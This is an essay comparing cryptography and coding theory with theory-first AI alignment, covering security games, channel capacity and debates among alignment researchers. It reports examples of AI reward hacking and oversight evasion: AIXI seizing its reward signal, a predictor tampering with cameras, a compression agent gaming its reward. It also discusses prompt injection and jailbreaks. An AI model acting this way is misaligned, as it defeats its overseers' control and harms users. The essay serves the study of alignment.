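# Where cryptography and coding theory fail as reference classes for theory-first alignment

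## What is being compared

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. This is difficult because engineers train current systems instead of writing their goals in code. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and any goals or habits the system acquires are stored somewhere in those numbers. A system that behaves well on every test may have learned what its designers wanted, or something that matches it only in the situations they thought to test.

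Most alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, probe it, find a fault and change the training. A minority doubt that this will be enough for systems far more capable than people. Their approach, theory-first alignment, seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about AI systems' goals and behaviour before relying on practical methods, or as a condition of relying on them.

Three programmes show the range of theory-first alignment. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that with such a theory, researchers could prove within a model that a given AI design is aligned or unaligned. Agent foundations researchers want to formalise the underlying concepts, including agency,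 optimisation strength, decision theory and abstraction, according to *Theory*, a page in an online review of AI safety research. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tries to turn explanations of a neural network's behaviour into formal objects that a computer can search for, and then to use them to predict which unfamiliar inputs would make the network behave in extreme ways.

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that most of the agenda's work still lay ahead. Outsiders therefore have few results for judging whether this kind of research will succeed, so they might look at how similar efforts turned out in the past.

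### The inference

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone thinks similar enough to a new case to predict its outcome. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach observed in 1949, in a passage that *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes, that a single event belongs to many such classes and that different classes give it different probabilities. Hajek makes the same point in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, noting that an event's probability can change depending on how one classifies it. For example, statistics on smokers and statistics on marathon runners give different life expectancies for a forty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons, though both sets of statistics may be accurate.

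An insurer can at least look for data on marathon runners who smoke. Nobody has compiled the outcomes of mathematical research programmes, so a forecast about one depends more on the choice of reference class. Some advocates of theory-first alignment choose cryptography and coding theory.

1. In cryptography and in coding theory, abstract mathematical theory came first, and guarantees for deployed systems came later and rested on it.
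2. Theory-first alignment resembles the theoretical work in those two fields.
3. So theory-first alignment may pay off in the same way.

Both fields have reached deployment. Encryption protects payments and web traffic, and error-correcting codes protect data in disk drives and phone calls. These codes also protect printed data. *Algorithmic coding theory*, a handbook chapter, gives the example of MaxiCode, the bar code that the parcel company UPS uses.

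The argument depends on what "resembles" and "may" mean. Any two bodies of mathematics resemble each other somehow, so the conclusion follows only if alignment theory resembles the two older fields in whatever made their theory useful. If "may" means only that abstract mathematics can end up governing practice, two examples are enough, but if it means that alignment theory is likely to succeed, the argument needs much more, including some idea of how often comparable theories failed.

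To judge the resemblance, we need to know how theory works in each field. It works differently in the two, and a small example from each shows how.

### Cryptography: guessing which of two messages

Cryptography is the study of methods for protecting information against an opponent. For a long time, people considered a cipher secure until somebody broke it. Modern cryptographers instead begin with a security definition, a mathematical statement of what it means for a system to be secure, which they usually write as a game. In the common form, which Shoup (2004) describes, an attacker plays against a "challenger" that follows fixed rules. The system is secure if no efficient attacker can make a certain event happen with a probability noticeably different from a target, typically 0 or 1/2.

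For encryption, the basic game has three moves.

1. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length and submits both.
2. The challenger picks a secret key at random, tosses a coin to select one of the messages, encrypts it, and hands over the resulting ciphertext.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker who ignores the ciphertext will be right half the time. An attacker's advantage is the distance between their probability of guessing right and 1/2, so someone who is right 57% of the time has an advantage of 0.07. (Some textbooks double this figure so that it runs from 0 to 1.) A cipher is secure if every efficient attacker's advantage against it is too small to matter in practice, say 2^−100.

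The game is strict enough that a cipher with a huge number of possible keys can still lose. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another according to a secret table, has about 4 × 10^26 possible tables for the English alphabet. An attacker can beat it by submitting AA and AB. If the two letters of the ciphertext match, the challenger encrypted AA; if they differ, it was AB. The attacker wins every time, with the largest possible advantage, without working out the table. A cipher that survives the game must hide every usable fact about the message except its length. The game requires messages of equal length because most practical ciphers reveal length.

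The game is based on a threat model, which states what an opponent knows, can do and wants. The system is meant to withstand that opponent. *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a set of teaching notes, breaks the threat model into questions about the attacker's access, power and goal. In the game above, the attacker has access to one ciphertext, made from one of two messages they chose. Their power is any computation that finishes in a reasonable time. Their goal is only to tell the two messages apart, which is far easier than reading an unknown message, so a cipher that passes also protects against the harder attack. Other versions of the game give the attacker more access, and cryptographers have revised their definitions over the years.

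The one-time pad passes this test with an advantage of exactly zero, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. It uses a random key exactly as long as the message and flips each bit of the message wherever the key has a 1. Every possible ciphertext is equally likely whichever message the challenger picked, so the ciphertext doesn't help the attacker. However, two people who want to exchange a one-gigabyte film must already share a one-gigabyte key, and they can use it only once. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that long keys are unavoidable, because perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

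Practical ciphers have short keys, often of 128 bits. An attacker with unlimited time could try all 2^128 of them on a long ciphertext and see which of the two messages came out, so the definition for practical ciphers has to consider only efficient attackers. Nobody knows how to prove outright that no efficient attack exists. Cryptographers instead rely on a hardness assumption, an unproven but well-tested claim that nobody can solve some mathematical problem efficiently. The cryptographer David Pointcheval gives integer factoring (finding the primes that multiply to a given large number) and the discrete logarithm as examples of such problems in his lecture slides.

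A reduction links the assumption to the cipher by proving that anyone who breaks the cipher could also solve the problem assumed to be hard. For example, suppose a program called a generator stretches a 128-bit key into a very long string that looks random, and a cipher uses that string in place of the one-time pad's enormous key. The hardness assumption is that no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from truly random bits.

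Suppose an efficient attacker wins the guessing game against this cipher 60% of the time. A tester who wants to know whether a string came from the generator or from a truly random source can use that attacker. The tester acts as the challenger, taking the attacker's two messages, choosing one by coin toss, encrypting it with the string, and giving the attacker the result. If the string is truly random, the attacker is facing a one-time pad and guesses right exactly 50% of the time. If the string came from the generator, the attacker guesses right 60% of the time. The tester therefore answers "generator" whenever the attacker is right, and gives that answer ten percentage points more often for strings from the generator than for truly random ones. The assumption rules out efficient tests of this kind, so if it holds, no such attacker exists.

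The tester never needed to know how the attacker wins the game. The proof covers every efficient method of winning, including those nobody has thought of yet. This is a large part of the appeal for people who worry about AI systems cleverer than their designers. But the proof doesn't cover attacks outside the game, such as bribing a clerk or measuring the chip's power consumption.

According to Pointcheval, a proof of this kind needs a formal security model, acceptable computational assumptions, and a reduction connecting them. The result is a conditional guarantee, meaning that the proved property holds only if stated assumptions about the attacker, the mathematics and the implementation hold. Any of these assumptions may fail. The attacker may have more access than the model allowed for, somebody may find a fast way to factor large numbers, or a programmer may use the same key string twice.

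The evidence for cryptography's mathematical assumptions is largely that people have tried to break them and failed. Cryptanalysis is the organised attempt to break ciphers and protocols, including one's own. Cryptanalysts have spent decades looking for a fast way to factor large numbers, and others trust factoring-based systems because they have not found one. So cryptography was never pure theory. Its proofs show that a complicated cipher is secure if a simpler problem is hard, and many people then try to solve the simpler problem.

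### Coding theory: a channel that flips bits

Coding theory starts from a different problem, which is how to get data intact through a medium that corrupts it. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* describes coding theory as the creation of practical encoding and decoding systems for this purpose, and information theory as the study of the best any such system could achieve. Its examples include a telephone line, the radio link from the Galileo spacecraft at Jupiter, and a disk drive, where the message travels through time instead of space. In each case the corruption comes from noise, not from anyone trying to alter the data.

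The simplest model is a channel that flips each bit independently with probability p, and p is the full description of the threat. If p is 0.11, about one bit in nine arrives wrong.

The obvious remedy is repetition. The sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote. The vote goes wrong only if the channel flips two or three of the copies, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.0323 + 0.0013 ≈ 0.034.

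Sending each bit three times reduces the error per bit from 11% to about 3.4%, but it also lowers the rate, the number of message bits per transmitted bit, to 1/3. A thousand-bit message would still arrive with about 34 mistakes. Five copies reduce the error to about 1.1%, at a rate of 1/5. Moitra (2022), in *Error Correction and Shannon’s Noisy Coding Theorem*, points out that under repetition, longer messages need more copies of each bit for the whole message to stay reliable. Until 1948, Moitra adds, most scientists believed that every scheme had this problem, so that near-certainty would require a rate near zero.

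In that year Shannon proved them wrong. Every channel of this kind has a channel capacity, the highest rate at which data can cross it with error as small as one likes. For the bit-flipping channel the capacity is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures how much uncertainty the noise adds per bit. When p = 0, there is no noise, so H(p) is 0 and the capacity is 1. When p = 0.5, the output is random whatever the input, so H(p) is 1 and the capacity is 0. When p = 0.11, the two terms of H(p) are about 0.35 and 0.15, so H(p) and the capacity are both about 0.5.

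By Shannon's theorem, there are codes at any rate below capacity that make the probability of a decoding error as small as one likes, if the blocks are long enough. No code can do this at a rate above capacity, where the probability of error approaches 1 as the blocks get longer. For p = 0.11, a sender using slightly more than two transmitted bits per message bit can have practically perfect transmission, while one who simply sends each bit three times gets an error rate of 3.4%.

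A rough count shows where the figure comes from. If the sender uses blocks of 1,000 bits, the channel will flip about 110 of them, and there are roughly 2^500 ways of choosing which. So for each transmitted block, there is a set of roughly 2^500 strings that the receiver might plausibly see. The receiver can tell blocks apart only if these sets hardly overlap, and since there are 2^1000 strings in all, there is room for about 2^500 sets. That is enough to give every 500-bit message its own block, so the rate is 500 message bits per 1,000 transmitted bits, or one half.

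The count explains why codes cannot be reliable at rates above capacity. To show that they can come close to that limit, Shannon chose the blocks at random. He calculated the average error over all the codes this could produce and found that it was tiny as long as the rate stayed below capacity. At least one code must do as well as the average, so a good code must exist.

The proof does not show which one. Moitra calls its procedure hopeless in practice, because encoding and decoding would take far too long and writing down the code would take far too much space. In the example above, the sender and the receiver would each need a list of about 2^500 entries. *Algorithmic coding theory* treats decoding as the harder problem, because a random code has no structure that would let a receiver find the right message quickly. Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2013) write in *What Happens When the Noise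 is Stochastic* that the biggest question Shannon left unsolved was how to find an explicit code near capacity with efficient encoding and decoding.

So in 1948 engineers had a limit to aim at but no practical way of reaching it. They could still use it to measure how far a code fell short. MacKay calculates that a designer who wanted a disk drive with one error in 10^15 bits, and had only drives that flip a tenth of their bits, would need about sixty of them using repetition. *Three Concepts* (Myllymäki and Tirri, 2005) compares this figure with Shannon's limit, under which two drives would be enough. Later coding theorists could measure how much of the gap between sixty and two each new code closed.

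Shannon assumed that noise is random. Richard Hamming, whose founding paper on error-correcting codes followed in 1950, assumed that noise could flip up to a fixed number of bits, wherever the flips would do the most harm. As Guruswami and colleagues explain, a code that withstands a given fraction of worst-case errors also withstands random noise at a slightly lower level, so Hamming's standard is harder to meet. Certified robustness in machine learning is a similar guarantee, a proof that no input change up to a stated size can change a model's output.

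### Where the comparison comes under pressure

Critics of the inference mostly dispute its second step. They say cryptography and coding theory had features that made theoretical work productive, and that alignment lacks some or all of them.

The most obvious feature cryptography and coding theory share is a specified threat. A cryptographer specifies the attacker's access, power and goal, but leaves the method open. A coding theorist specifies an error probability or a maximum number of errors. In alignment, the danger may come from the same system the theorist hopes to prove something about, and it is still unclear what a specification of that threat would contain.

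Cryptography and coding theory also study fixed objects. A cipher is a short algorithm, and a code is a rule for turning messages into longer strings. Designers specify either one completely before anyone proves a theorem about it. A trained network comes from a process that its makers steer only loosely, and the next training run will produce a different network.

The comparison also covers whether researchers can recognise success and failure. A cryptanalyst can show that a cipher is broken by winning the security game. An engineer testing a code can compare the decoded message with the original. Whether researchers could similarly tell that an alignment method had worked or failed is a separate question from whether they could define the threat.

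All of this assumes that people know what they want proved. A specification states precisely what a system should do, so that someone can check the system's behaviour against it. For a code, the specification is almost trivial, since the message that comes out should be the message that went in. Finding one for a cipher took real work, but the parties who wanted secrecy wanted much the same thing. For an alignment theorem, somebody would have to write a specification of acceptable goals and behaviour that the people affected could accept.

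## Three views of what the comparison shows

Researchers who know about these differences still disagree about how much they matter. Some treat cryptography as a model for alignment. Others think the comparison misleads people about what theory can do for deep learning. A third group borrows definitions and proof methods from cryptography for particular problems, but doesn't treat its success as evidence of how alignment will go. Coding theory rarely comes up in these arguments, although it is relevant to one of them.

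### Cryptography as a model to follow

Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that with a mathematical model, researchers could prove that an AI design is aligned if certain assumptions hold, and would then only need to become confident in those assumptions. By contrast, if an informal argument for safety has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of being right, and some steps may hide unstated assumptions. Kosoy set out the philosophy behind this approach in 2018 and wrote in 2023 that she still mostly stood by it.

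She doesn't think a proof would make anyone certain. A provably secure protocol can't protect a user whose password is their birthday. Similarly, she expects that alignment researchers will have to check their assumptions against the real system, perhaps with help from physics or cognitive science. A proof with ten doubtful assumptions leaves as much room for error as an argument with ten doubtful steps. The proof's advantage is that the theorem states its assumptions, so people know what to check.

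One problem on Kosoy's agenda shows both the advantage and its limits. An agent has two buttons. In one world, button A leads permanently to a good state and button B permanently to a bad one; in another, the buttons are swapped. The agent can't find out which world it is in without pressing a button, and then it is too late, so no learning method can guarantee good results in both worlds. The usual guarantees for agents that learn from rewards avoid this problem by assuming that every action is reversible. Kosoy points out that this is obviously false of the real world, where an agent can jump off a cliff. The theory makes the bad assumption easy to see, but the guarantees won't apply to the systems people care about until somebody replaces the assumption.

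Kosoy's second argument is that experimental data is a poor guide to new situations unless a theory connects the two. Coding theory is a clearer example than cryptography. An engineer who measures that a line flips 11% of bits can use Shannon's theorem to predict what codes can achieve at block lengths nobody has tried. The prediction fails if the noise on the line changes, and changed conditions are the main worry with AI systems. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said that a defence against dangerous AI would need systems better than people at modelling the world and making long-term plans. Such systems would work far outside the human-written data that language models learn from, and she thinks it is extremely unclear whether they would stay aligned.

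Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for checking an AI's outputs against a safety specification before they take effect. Its advocates argue that testing alone cannot give a rigorous guarantee, because testers cannot try every input and every future environment (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). This is true, but it doesn't show that a proof could cover those environments.

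Kosoy also argues for making the theory as broad as possible. If an AI lacks some aspect of intelligent agency that researchers don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity. If it has that aspect, nobody knows why or how, and it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target. Experimental researchers would reject the second claim, since people often steer things they have no theory of. Kosoy compares a theory of agents to the concepts of heat and entropy, which make it easier to reason about engines. Those concepts do help, but engineers had been building useful steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics.

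Alignment research may not have a century. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that her agenda will lead to a solution, but much less sure that it will do so in time. She told Petillo she expected multiple decades before AI posed an existential risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has supported her work, thinks there is much less time, and she said it had moved from foundational mathematics to outreach and policy for that reason.

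In *AI safety mindset*, a wiki page last updated in 2017, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from cryptography's record of failed designs. Most bridges built by competent engineers stay up, but most ciphers are insecure, including many that their inventors thought unbreakable. A cryptographer has to find a design that resists every possible attack, while a bridge builder only has to find one that works. Even a cipher that has survived every attack so far may not survive the next.

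His main example is the Enigma machine, which the German military used in the Second World War. Its designers added a component called a reflector, which sent each letter back through the machine's wheels for more scrambling. The reflector also meant that no letter could encrypt to itself. In the guessing game from the previous section, an attacker could submit one message of a hundred As and another of a hundred Bs. If an A appears in the ciphertext, the encrypted message was the Bs, and if a B appears, it was the As. Assuming the other 25 letters are about equally likely, the attacker will be right about 99% of the time.

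People defended Enigma by pointing to the enormous number of steps it went through before repeating. Yudkowsky says such arguments have proved too unreliable in cryptography unless someone can put them in mathematical form. Cryptographers therefore prefer systems simple enough to reason about mathematically.

Yudkowsky expects AI designs to fail for a similar reason, because a powerful AI will search hard for whatever scores best by its own criterion. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. Yudkowsky answers that the AI could earn far more reward by arranging to receive an encrypted stream of zeros, which looks random, and then the key. With the key, it could compress the entire stream to almost nothing.

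He also values formal proposals because critics can refute them in a way that "compels agreement". His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control the agent by controlling the signal. Nick Hay, a student of his, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Nobody could reply that AIXI wasn't meant to do that, because the formula determines what AIXI would do.

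This is a good argument for formalising proposals, but it has limits. The agreement was about AIXI, which is uncomputable and so can never be run. Finding a flaw in a formal design is also much easier than showing that it has none, and showing that a trained network resembles the design is harder still.

Yudkowsky knows that a proof can miss the attack that matters. He describes a builder who correctly proves that a program will answer only "Yep" or "Nope" to a password, and will never answer "Yep" to a wrong one. The proof doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer. The program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. There are about 2 × 10^28 possible passwords of 20 lower-case letters, but an attacker who can time the answers precisely needs to test at most 26 letters in each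 of 20 positions, or 520 in all, repeating each test enough times to average out random delays.

*AI safety mindset* also describes the analogy's limits. Yudkowsky writes that the mindset for AI is "not identical" to the security mindset, because if everything goes right the AI should not be an adversary, and he calls one of his own comparisons "not a perfect analogy". He adds that the last part of the AI safety mindset, the rule that people should never end up facing a superhuman adversary, has no strong analogue in traditional computer security. Cryptographers can't choose what their attackers want, so they try to build systems that are secure regardless. Yudkowsky's first line of defence is an AI that doesn't want to cause harm, and cryptography has no theorems about how to produce one. The researcher Quintin Pope goes further and rejects the security analogy for alignment.

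### The comparison as misleading

*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts arguing for experimental safety work, contains an early version of the opposing case. The second post, *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, describes most machine learning research as empirical and says it advances by improving well-defined metrics. According to a later post, on doing tractable research without speeding up AI capabilities, information security practitioners try to raise the cost of attacks rather than look for airtight guarantees. Even RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the unproven assumption that factoring is hard.

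A reader replied in the comments that cryptography nevertheless had a good record, because people who aimed at rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions had produced innovations extremely valuable to computer security. One author agreed that cryptography suits proofs, but replied that encryption is a small part of security, since a proof about an algorithm doesn't cover how to keep the key private. The author added that theory is more limited for deep learning than for cryptography.

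The reader accepted both points but still wanted to know how much theoretical research had improved security beyond what would have happened without it. The reader was also interested because work on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to report what it knows, seemed to use a style of reasoning close to cryptography's. By the end, the two agreed that cryptography's theory had worked, but they still disagreed about whether deep learning was the kind of thing such a theory could describe.

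The authors argued that theory was limited because attempts to improve AI capabilities through mathematical proof had largely not worked, which they thought made proofs unlikely to work for safety. Morgan Rogers disputed this in the comments on the second post. Rogers argued that theory had dominated machine learning for decades, and that developers gave it up because automated learning produced more capable systems, whereas safety might require them to accept less capable ones. Rogers added that researchers had used theory to predict some failures of machine learning systems before anyone saw them in practice, and that plenty of people were already doing iterative engineering.

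Rogers is right that a method that is bad for raising performance can still be good for establishing guarantees. But a guarantee available only for weaker systems doesn't help much if developers build the stronger ones. Kosoy accepts the critics' premise. She told Petillo that she doesn't focus on deep learning because researchers have no good mathematical theory of why it works. She hopes to fit such a theory into her own once somebody finds it, and she points out that future AI may use different algorithms.

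*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) makes a more technical version of the objection, arguing that provable defences need a security assumption, something the defender can rely on the attacker not to overcome. In cryptography this may be the hardness of factoring, and in systems security it may be a part of the computer that the attacker can't tamper with. For AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or running code, it is unclear what assumption could support a proof that they resist manipulation.

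Critics also doubt that researchers could write down what they want to prove. Wei Dai, who has worked on provable security in cryptography, raised this in the comments on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, a proposal for AI, hardware and social institutions with mathematical guarantees. Dai asked whether any expert in formal methods thought it feasible to define the relevant attacks and the defences against them, given that cryptographers had needed decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler. Dai also quoted an earlier essay's question about how anyone could define whether a person or an AI had been "subverted" without referring to its goals. Another fear of Dai's was that a safety proof would be mistaken or use the wrong definition of safety, as often happens with security proofs in cryptography.

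Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author the main paper on Guaranteed Safe AI, made a similar objection in the same discussion. He challenged its supporters to write a safety specification for a biology lab that would block dangerous outcomes without blocking legitimate research. He also offered to bet up to $10,000 at ten to one that nobody would produce a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked, one of the simplest things the proposal called for, by the end of 2026. A supporter took the bet. Another commenter noted that any definition of "picking a lock" would have holes its authors hadn't foreseen, so finding a good definition was a large part of the difficulty. The supporter later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project had started in six months. That estimate reflects how few people were trying and is only weak evidence about whether the lock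 is possible.

Newer theoretical papers are mixed on theory-first alignment. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), checking a system against a formal specification quickly becomes computationally hard, which limits the prospects for any general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended conditions. It allows that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) criticizes existing theoretical frameworks for fitting particular toy scenarios, chosen so that guarantees could be proved. But it also makes a good argument for theory, which is that nobody can run experiments on AI systems that don't exist yet, and mathematics is one of the few ways to study them in advance.

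### Borrowing the methods without the forecast

If theory can solve the narrow problems in alignment, researchers can look for those and leave open whether it can ever solve the rest. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) takes this approach to access control, which governs what an AI agent may read or do. It replaces the usual vague aims of helpfulness and harmlessness with two games. The completeness game tests whether the system behaves correctly when not under attack, and the security game tests whether it withstands manipulation.

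An attacker might send an email assistant a message containing hidden instructions to forward its owner's bank statements. In the security game, the attacker wins if the assistant forwards them. An assistant that refuses every request can never lose this game, but it fails the completeness game because it won't send the emails its owner asks for. Together, the two games make the trade-off between security and usefulness precise without requiring a definition of human values.

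Part of the motive is frustration with trial-and-error defences. *A perspective on AI safety* says that protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) can look convincing until a new attacker adapts to them. Cryptographers have long distrusted defences that come without an explanation of why they should hold. The paper favours combining cryptography's rigour with experimental work on AI.

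Any proof that the attacker can't win a game still rests on an assumption. One solution is to move the guarantee from the neural network to ordinary software around it. For example, a fixed program could block any email to an address the owner hasn't approved, whatever the network outputs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* favours fixed guardrails of this kind, but warns that the agent layers where they would go are not yet well defined.

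Steve Omohundro, a supporter of provable safety, takes a similar approach. Proving things about a large network directly is difficult, partly because simple methods for bounding its output give bounds too wide to be useful. He gives the example of x − x, where x can be anything from 0 to 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies of x separately can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. In a network with billions of operations, such errors accumulate. Omohundro would leave the network unexplained and require it to produce a simpler program, along with a proof that the program meets the safety requirements. His stated aim is infrastructure that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break in specified ways, such as by extracting a cryptographic key.

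Dai replied to one version of the third view that it was more feasible because it was much less ambitious, but that for the same reason it left out many of the dangers, including biological weapons designed by AI. This view's main drawback is that, although a narrower problem is easier to define and prove things about, even a perfect solution may leave most of the risk unaddressed.

Other researchers work on individual problems to make progress on alignment as a whole. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes alternating between inventing a plausible alignment algorithm and inventing a plausible story of how it fails. One of his starting points is an AI that observes the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after each action. If people choose actions based on those predictions, an obvious way for this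 to fail is that the AI tampers with the cameras.

Christiano gives a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that appears to work, meaning that he and his colleagues can't think of a plausible way for it to go badly wrong. He expects even a failed search to be useful, because it would turn up simple cases where misalignment seems inevitable. But his test for success is weaker than cryptography's. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, whom Yudkowsky quotes, warns that anyone can design a cipher they can't break themselves. People have reason to trust a cipher only after other experts have spent years trying and failing to break it.

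An ARC staff member describes its more recent work as a cycle in which concrete technical problems clarify the larger question, and the clearer question leads to further technical progress. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* agenda also breaks alignment into parts, including how training shapes the way a model generalises.

The three views overlap more than their labels suggest. Hatfield-Dodds, for instance, wants formal verification alongside experiments. The views conflict most over what to study. Kosoy wants a theory of agents in general, her critics want results about the networks people are training, and the third group is content with proofs about something much smaller than either.

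| | Cryptography is a model to follow | The comparison misleads | Borrow the methods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | An AI searching for high scores strains a design much as an attacker would | No known assumption about AI agents can play the part of "factoring is hard" | Specify one kind of attacker at a time |
| **Object** | Intelligent agents in general, including ones nobody has built | Trained networks, for which there is no adequate theory | A small part of the system, such as its access rules |
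| **Success** | A proof within a model, plus checks that its assumptions hold | Measured improvement in real systems, since proofs and definitions can be wrong | An attacker can't win a defined game, or nobody can find a failure story |
| **Target** | Mathematics can eventually capture goals and values | Nobody knows how to write the specification | Define only the property the problem needs |

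## Whether alignment has an adversary that can be specified

Shannon, Hamming and the cryptographers proved theorems about different kinds of opposition. Shannon assumed random noise, Hamming assumed a limited number of errors placed wherever they do the most harm, and cryptographers assume an attacker who can follow any strategy within a limit on computation.

A code that handles random noise well can still fail against errors chosen by an opponent. Suppose a sender transmits each bit of a 1,000-bit message five times, over a line that flips 1% of bits at random. The line will flip about 50 of the 5,000 transmitted bits, but the receiver will still recover the whole message about 99% of the time by taking a majority vote on each bit, because a vote goes wrong only if the noise flips at least three of the five copies. An opponent who chooses which bits to flip can corrupt the message with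 three flips, so the code is guaranteed to correct only two chosen errors.

Coding theorists limit the damage in both cases, but cryptographers can't, because an attacker who intercepts a ciphertext can do anything with it. Cryptographers instead limit the attacker's computing power, which works because attacking takes vastly more computation than defending.

### The price of guessing a key

A 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. An attacker who tries 10^18 of them per second needs about 10^13 years to try them all, and on average half that to find the key. Even the average is several hundred times the age of the universe. But someone who has the key can encrypt a gigabyte on a laptop in about a second.

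Each extra bit of key doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the defender's. With AES, the most widely used cipher, moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key takes about 40% more computing per message and makes a brute-force search for the key 3.4 × 10^38 times longer. A cryptographer therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of the attacker's computing power.

These figures apply to an attacker who can only guess. The substitution cipher from the first section also had far too many keys to try, but an attacker could beat it with a pair of two-letter messages. The gap in effort exists only if nobody can find a shortcut, which is why cryptographers need hardness assumptions.

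To borrow this kind of argument, alignment researchers would have to specify their own threat model. The adversary might be a malicious user, the pressure training exerts towards high scores, or the trained model itself. They would also need some reason to think that attacking takes much more effort than defending.

### A malicious user

A user who wants an AI system to do something harmful looks most like the attackers in cryptography. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that research on such attackers once had a clear threat model but no longer does.

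The adversary was clearly specified for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. The attacker wins if small changes to a picture make the program mislabel it, for example by labelling a cat as guacamole. The usual rules limit the change to each pixel, for example to 8/255, which means that brightness values on a scale from 0 to 255 can shift by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. These rules are closer to Hamming's than to a cryptographer's, because they limit the changes to the picture but not the attacker's computing power. Unlike Hamming's noise, which flips a few bits, the attacker can alter every pixel slightly.

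The bound let researchers compare defences on equal terms, and it made certified robustness possible. Researchers knew that a real attacker might ignore it, so resisting attacks within the bound was necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Rando and colleagues report that even the bounded problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

Image classification also had a specified adversary, and that wasn't enough to make it secure, which complicates the critics' explanation of why cryptography succeeded. It lacked cryptography's large gap between the computation needed to attack and the computation needed to defend. Automated attacks consistently found the most damaging small changes to images, and researchers have found no defense that works like adding a bit to a key, which doubles the work of a brute-force search but adds little to the defender's.

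Attacks on language models don't even have the bound, because failure is defined differently. If someone replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and an image classifier answers "dog", the classifier is right, so an attack on it has to keep the picture looking much the same. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the user typed, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Researchers almost always let the attacker enter anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. Allowing this for image classifiers would make the problem trivial, since the attacker could damage the classifier until it fails, but someone looking for dangerous information from a language model may not care if the rest of the model gets worse.

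What counts as a win is also unclear, because "harmful" has no formal definition and researchers often ask another language model to judge. Some apparent wins achieve nothing, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied. The email assistant in the previous section is an easier case, because researchers can check whether it forwarded the bank statements. In the access-control game, researchers can therefore specify the attacker's goal precisely, but there is still no natural limit on what the attacker writes.

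Rando and colleagues review six research areas and say that attacks are hard to bound in five of them. One of the five is machine unlearning, which researchers first defined as removing the influence of a single training example, so that nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen it. This definition resembles a security game, and exact solutions exist. With language models, researchers want to remove whole topics, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping the rest of the model's knowledge of biology, but they have no comparable definition of success.

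Nobody knows of a gap in effort that favours the defender here either. The strongest attacks on language models often come from human experts, and automated searches miss them, so a defender can't calculate how bad the worst case is. According to the paper, no existing defence provides security that anyone can formally analyse or quantify. Without such an analysis, nobody can say how much effort an attack takes.

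One of the opposing views the paper discusses is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones. They could bring back artificial limits, such as a maximum length for the text an attacker may add, but have mostly chosen not to. This is a fair point, and it means the missing bound is partly a choice. But a theorem about an artificially limited attacker wouldn't protect anyone from attackers without that limit.

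Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a classifier must give each image its correct label, while a language model only has to avoid ever giving certain information, such as how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take so many forms that this requirement is hard to define and even harder to test. Some also see promise in methods that look for signs of bad behaviour inside the model, but similar detectors for altered images eventually failed against newer attacks.

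Layers of filters and monitoring might also make failures rare enough. The paper accepts that such systems protect users, but objects that their complexity and secrecy prevent outsiders from testing them properly. Newer models may already be harder to attack on average, but Rando and colleagues had seen hardly any improvement in the worst case, and in 2025 most models could still produce harmful output under attack.

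Their advice partly favors theorists. They recommend working on formal, well-defined subproblems when the aim is scientific understanding, but still see value in demonstrating attacks on vaguer problems when the danger is clear and immediate. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on the formal problems, there is little hope of progress on the vaguer ones. The record on images shows that the formal problems may be very hard too.

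### Pressure towards a high score

A developer's own training process can also work against them, even if nobody intends any harm. Training searches for whatever scores well, and if the score is an imperfect measure of what the developer wanted, the search may find behavior that scores well but isn't what they wanted.

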